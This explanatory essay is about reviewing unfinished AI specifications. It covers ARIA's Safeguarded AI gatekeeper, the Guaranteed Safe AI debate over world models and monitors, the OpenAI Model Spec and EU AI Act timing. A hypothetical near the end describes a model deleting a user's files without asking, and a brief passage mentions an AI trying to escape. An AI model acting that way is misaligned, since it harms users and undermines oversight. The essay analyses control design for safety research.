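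Another reader objects that the agent might pay £50,000 by mistake. That can happen only if the limit is above £50,000, so the company can keep the rule and choose a lower limit.

Objections can together rule out a design even when each one alone leaves some way to complete it. Suppose the accounts department warns that with a limit below £500, staff would have to approve so many invoices that they would stop reading them. The finance director then says that the company can't accept a mistake of more than £200. No limit meets both objections, and a publisher who answers comments one at a time could easily miss this.

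Authors often reply that the missing part will fix a problem. This is a fair answer to the £50,000 mistake but not to the split invoices. Even when it is fair, it is only a promise until someone writes that part. For instance, when Hibbard complained about undefined terms in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky could agree and continue because a later version might define them.

### A framework for guaranteed safety

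The plan to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees had much larger gaps. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the first version of the thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme in February 2024. A revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. That May, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a family of such designs. It argued that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. It noted that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months.

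The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and supplies a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

If an AI ran an electricity grid, for example, the world model would describe how power stations, cables and demand respond to the AI's commands. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. The verifier would approve a plan only if it could show that, according to the model, the plan met this limit.

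Engineers had already built all three parts for narrow systems such as aircraft controllers, but nobody had built them for a highly capable AI working in an open environment. ARIA set out to develop a common modelling language, AI tools for writing models and finding proofs, and a first practical use.

Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately left room for different ways of supplying each part of their framework. Their scale for safety specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every situation. A critic who shows that level 7 is hopeless has not ruled out level 3, a handwritten rule about one limited property. The framework has a similar scale for world models. This flexibility suits a research programme, but it makes the framework very hard to refute.

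### Can anyone model the physical world?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly doubted that anyone could write a good enough world model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered them point by point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann quotes Andrew Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software contained no bugs that would make it fail, but no guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit.

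Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They answered that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argued that if AI systems can carry out elaborate and dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible.

This last argument is weak. Guaranteeing that an attacker can't black out a city takes a much more complete model of the grid than causing a blackout does, because the guarantee has to exclude every way of doing it and the attacker needs only one. The AI's own knowledge of the grid may also be in a form that people can't read or check.

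Ammann relied on the difference between accuracy and exactness. A model can correctly predict that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. If the model errs only on the side of caution, a proof based on it will hold in reality. But a cautious model rules out some safe actions, and a sufficiently cautious one rules out nearly every action. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool and had declined to co-author the framework, commented on Ammann's reply that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could find limits that were both reliable and useful.

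Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a system that acts in steps. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose the grid AI acts once a minute and ε is 1 in 10,000. The formula then guarantees about an 87% chance of a safe day (1,440 steps) and about a 36% chance of a safe week. The true chances might be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. But to guarantee a 99.9% chance of a safe day, ε would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. Reviewers in 2024 could check the formula but not the value of ε, because there was no model to measure.

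Ammann's answer was to shorten the period each proof has to cover. The advanced AI would share control with a simpler, more conservative controller. The verifier would only have to show that, for the next couple of steps, the grid would stay in a state the simpler controller could recover from. A separate monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to the simpler controller if they diverged.

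Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a little unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring checks for signs that it isn't. His objection to the name is stronger, since Ammann acknowledges that the approach does not promise "100% safety", which many people would expect from the word "guaranteed". In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the framework had not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since its proponents still had to convince people that the model matched the world.

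### What would count as success?

Ammann conceded that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommended it for electricity grids, supply chains and software. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary.

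If he is right, they are using different completions to show that the design works and that it matters, but a good case for the design needs a single completion that does both. Ammann's best candidate is secure software, since an AI trying to escape or cause havoc would often have to break into computers. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great but doubted that it amounted to an AI safety agenda.

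He also called the framework "vaporware", meaning software that people announce but never deliver. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the idea was less than a year old and its researchers had not promised any major projects for 2024. Both complaints were reasonable, since critics can't test a system until it exists and researchers need more than a few months to produce one.

Reviewers and authors can sometimes agree on a small test that would settle part of their argument. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed projects that might advance the approach. Hatfield-Dodds replied that most were "far too vague for me to have an opinion on". But he praised the proposal for a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked, and offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would make one by the end of 2026. A co-author of the framework wanted to take the bet.

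The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as picking, such as whether using a key printed from a photograph does. A good lock also wouldn't show that anyone could model a power grid. But a lock is a physical object that an expert can try to open, and if researchers could not produce a proof for something so simple, they would seem much less likely to produce one for a power grid.

### How ARIA's programme changed

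In version 1.1 of its thesis, ARIA credited one change to public feedback in general. Dalrymple wrote that people had raised concerns about whether the work would be usable, so ARIA brought forward its call for research on applications, which let potential users say early on what they needed. This is only ARIA's claim. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) followed in August.

ARIA made a much bigger change the next year, for other reasons. ARIA (2025) had asked research teams to apply by 1 October for a machine-learning project running from 2026 to the end of 2027. In November it announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped the selection. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the project was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway.

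Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, written in May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She adds that countries had become less likely to agree soon on using gatekeepers. ARIA therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

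The new direction is close to what the critics preferred. Dickson had contrasted proofs about software with proofs about physical events, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly liked the idea of using AI to write software that comes with proofs. But ARIA credits neither of them, and its main reason for the change contradicts another common criticism, that AI would not make formal proofs much easier until it was too late.

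The critics' case on that question is now somewhat weaker. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI systems' success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When they also had to write the program, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, but only 27% of the time in another, Lean. But checking a program against a written specification is much easier than modelling a power grid. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, and thought the models and specifications would be the hard part.

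One passage of the 2026 thesis has a clearer link to a critic. Dickson had asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one a proof described. Ammann quoted this question in her reply and suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. In the thesis, she lists the same difficulty among the challenges ARIA still has to solve, although ARIA could easily have thought of it independently.

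ARIA still hopes to reach power grids and other physical systems later, so the argument about world models remains open.

### Moving drafts and different readings

The authors may revise a specification before criticism of it arrives. OpenAI had already revised the Model Spec by the time Zhang and colleagues published their tests of an earlier version. Labels can also change meaning: someone who criticised ARIA's "Technical Area 2" in 2024 was writing about machine learning, but since 2026 the label has meant applications. A publisher can prevent this confusion by freezing the text during the comment period, but then any obvious mistake an early commenter finds stays in the text for everyone else until the period ends.

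Readers also interpret the same missing detail in different ways. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each piece of DNA was harmless to people, and said in his talk that doing so would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann argued for a narrower check. She said that showing that none of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell is enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. She admitted that this test would also block some helpful gene therapies. In a comment on her reply, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never proposed judging automatically which DNA is safe. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine could not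 make anything else.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection rules out a machine that must predict everything DNA can do, but not one that uses an approved list. The drawback of a list is that scientists often order DNA that nobody has made before, so the board would have to approve each new sequence. If the original proposal had described how the machine would decide whether to fill one example order, the critics could have discussed that drawback from the start.

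AI reviewers may also fill gaps in a specification in their own way. The model that ranked answers by the Model Spec may have done this because it had earlier been trained on human preferences.

### A sound text and a different model

Even a complete and well-written behaviour specification may not describe what the model does. Because OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models, training may lag behind the text. OpenAI gives three other reasons why its released models do not yet fully follow it:

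- Training may accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the text.
- No training can cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

Suppose a reviewer finds that a model deletes a user's files without asking, although the specification requires it to ask first. If training just hasn't caught up with the specification, a newer model should ask, and the reviewer can check again in three months. If the newer model still doesn't ask, training may have rewarded speed so heavily that the model learned to skip the question. Training may also have covered deleting emails but not files. Or the model may have learned to ask only when a request contains the word "delete", and this user wrote "clear out". The reviewer would see the same behavior in all three cases, and none of them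 is a reason to change the specification.

The Model Spec covers only the model, while ChatGPT includes other layers such as monitoring. A reviewer who finds a weak rule therefore can't tell whether another safeguard would catch the failure.

The gatekeeper design would avoid part of this problem. Its verifier checks what an AI proposes to do, so nobody has to know how the AI was trained or what it learned. This is an advantage over a behaviour specification, but only in areas where somebody can build the world model.

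### Legal duties without finished standards

An unfinished text causes more trouble when a law depends on it. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details, and a company that follows them will generally be presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

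The duties for hiring software were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other guidance. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

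Reviewers of the Act could object that "appropriate" was vague, but they could not say whether the duty was too strict or too weak. A standard might require counting how often the software ranks a good candidate too low, or comparing its errors for men and women. A company that built its tests around one measure might have to start again if the standard required the other.

Postponement spares companies from guessing what "appropriate" means, but job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for protection. Starting on time would have left regulators and courts to work out the meaning, and large companies with legal departments could have handled that uncertainty better than small ones. It would also have put more pressure on the standards bodies to finish. Neither choice is good, and lawmakers could have avoided some of the difficulty by writing a few minimum requirements into the Act.

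### When early review is worth it

Despite these limits, it usually makes sense to invite criticism early, because a specification is easier to change before anyone builds on it. Adding a weekly cap to the draft payment rule would take one sentence. If 300 companies had already built agents that followed the draft, all of them would have to change their software, and a fraudster could look for those that hadn't yet. Developers may not wait for the review to finish, as the early adoption of the Model Context Protocol showed. Authors are also more willing to abandon a design before they have spent much money on it.

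Early review can also waste experts' limited time on parts that the authors later drop. A vague draft may pass review because it contains nothing definite enough to criticize, and its publisher may then claim that experts examined it and found no serious fault.

A publisher can reduce both problems by first asking for objections that would apply no matter how the gaps are filled, then asking for comments again when the missing parts are ready. In the payment example, the company should deal with split invoices now and ask about the limit once it has a number to propose.

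Numbered versions let commenters say exactly which text they mean. Dalrymple opened version 1.1 with a list of changes and the reasons for them, so returning readers did not have to compare the whole document with the old one. Reviewers can see from a list of open issues which gaps the authors already know about. Ammann includes one in the 2026 thesis, asking, for example, whether people will still be able to steer the most capable AI models through 2030. Readers who see a problem missing from such a list have a good reason to write in.

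Readers may fill a gap in a specification in different ways without noticing, and worked examples make this less likely. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer starts on the plan, while the rejected one starts with ethical questions. The example settles a case that a general instruction to assume good intentions might leave unclear. OpenAI also found that its staff could often agree once they had written down a trade-off precisely.

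Authors can write tests before there is anything to run them on. For the payment rule, a test might require the agent to stop and ask if one supplier sends 20 invoices for £500 each in a day. The draft rule fails this test at any limit above £500, and at any lower limit it would fail a similar test with smaller invoices. The company could discover this on paper, before choosing a limit or writing any software.
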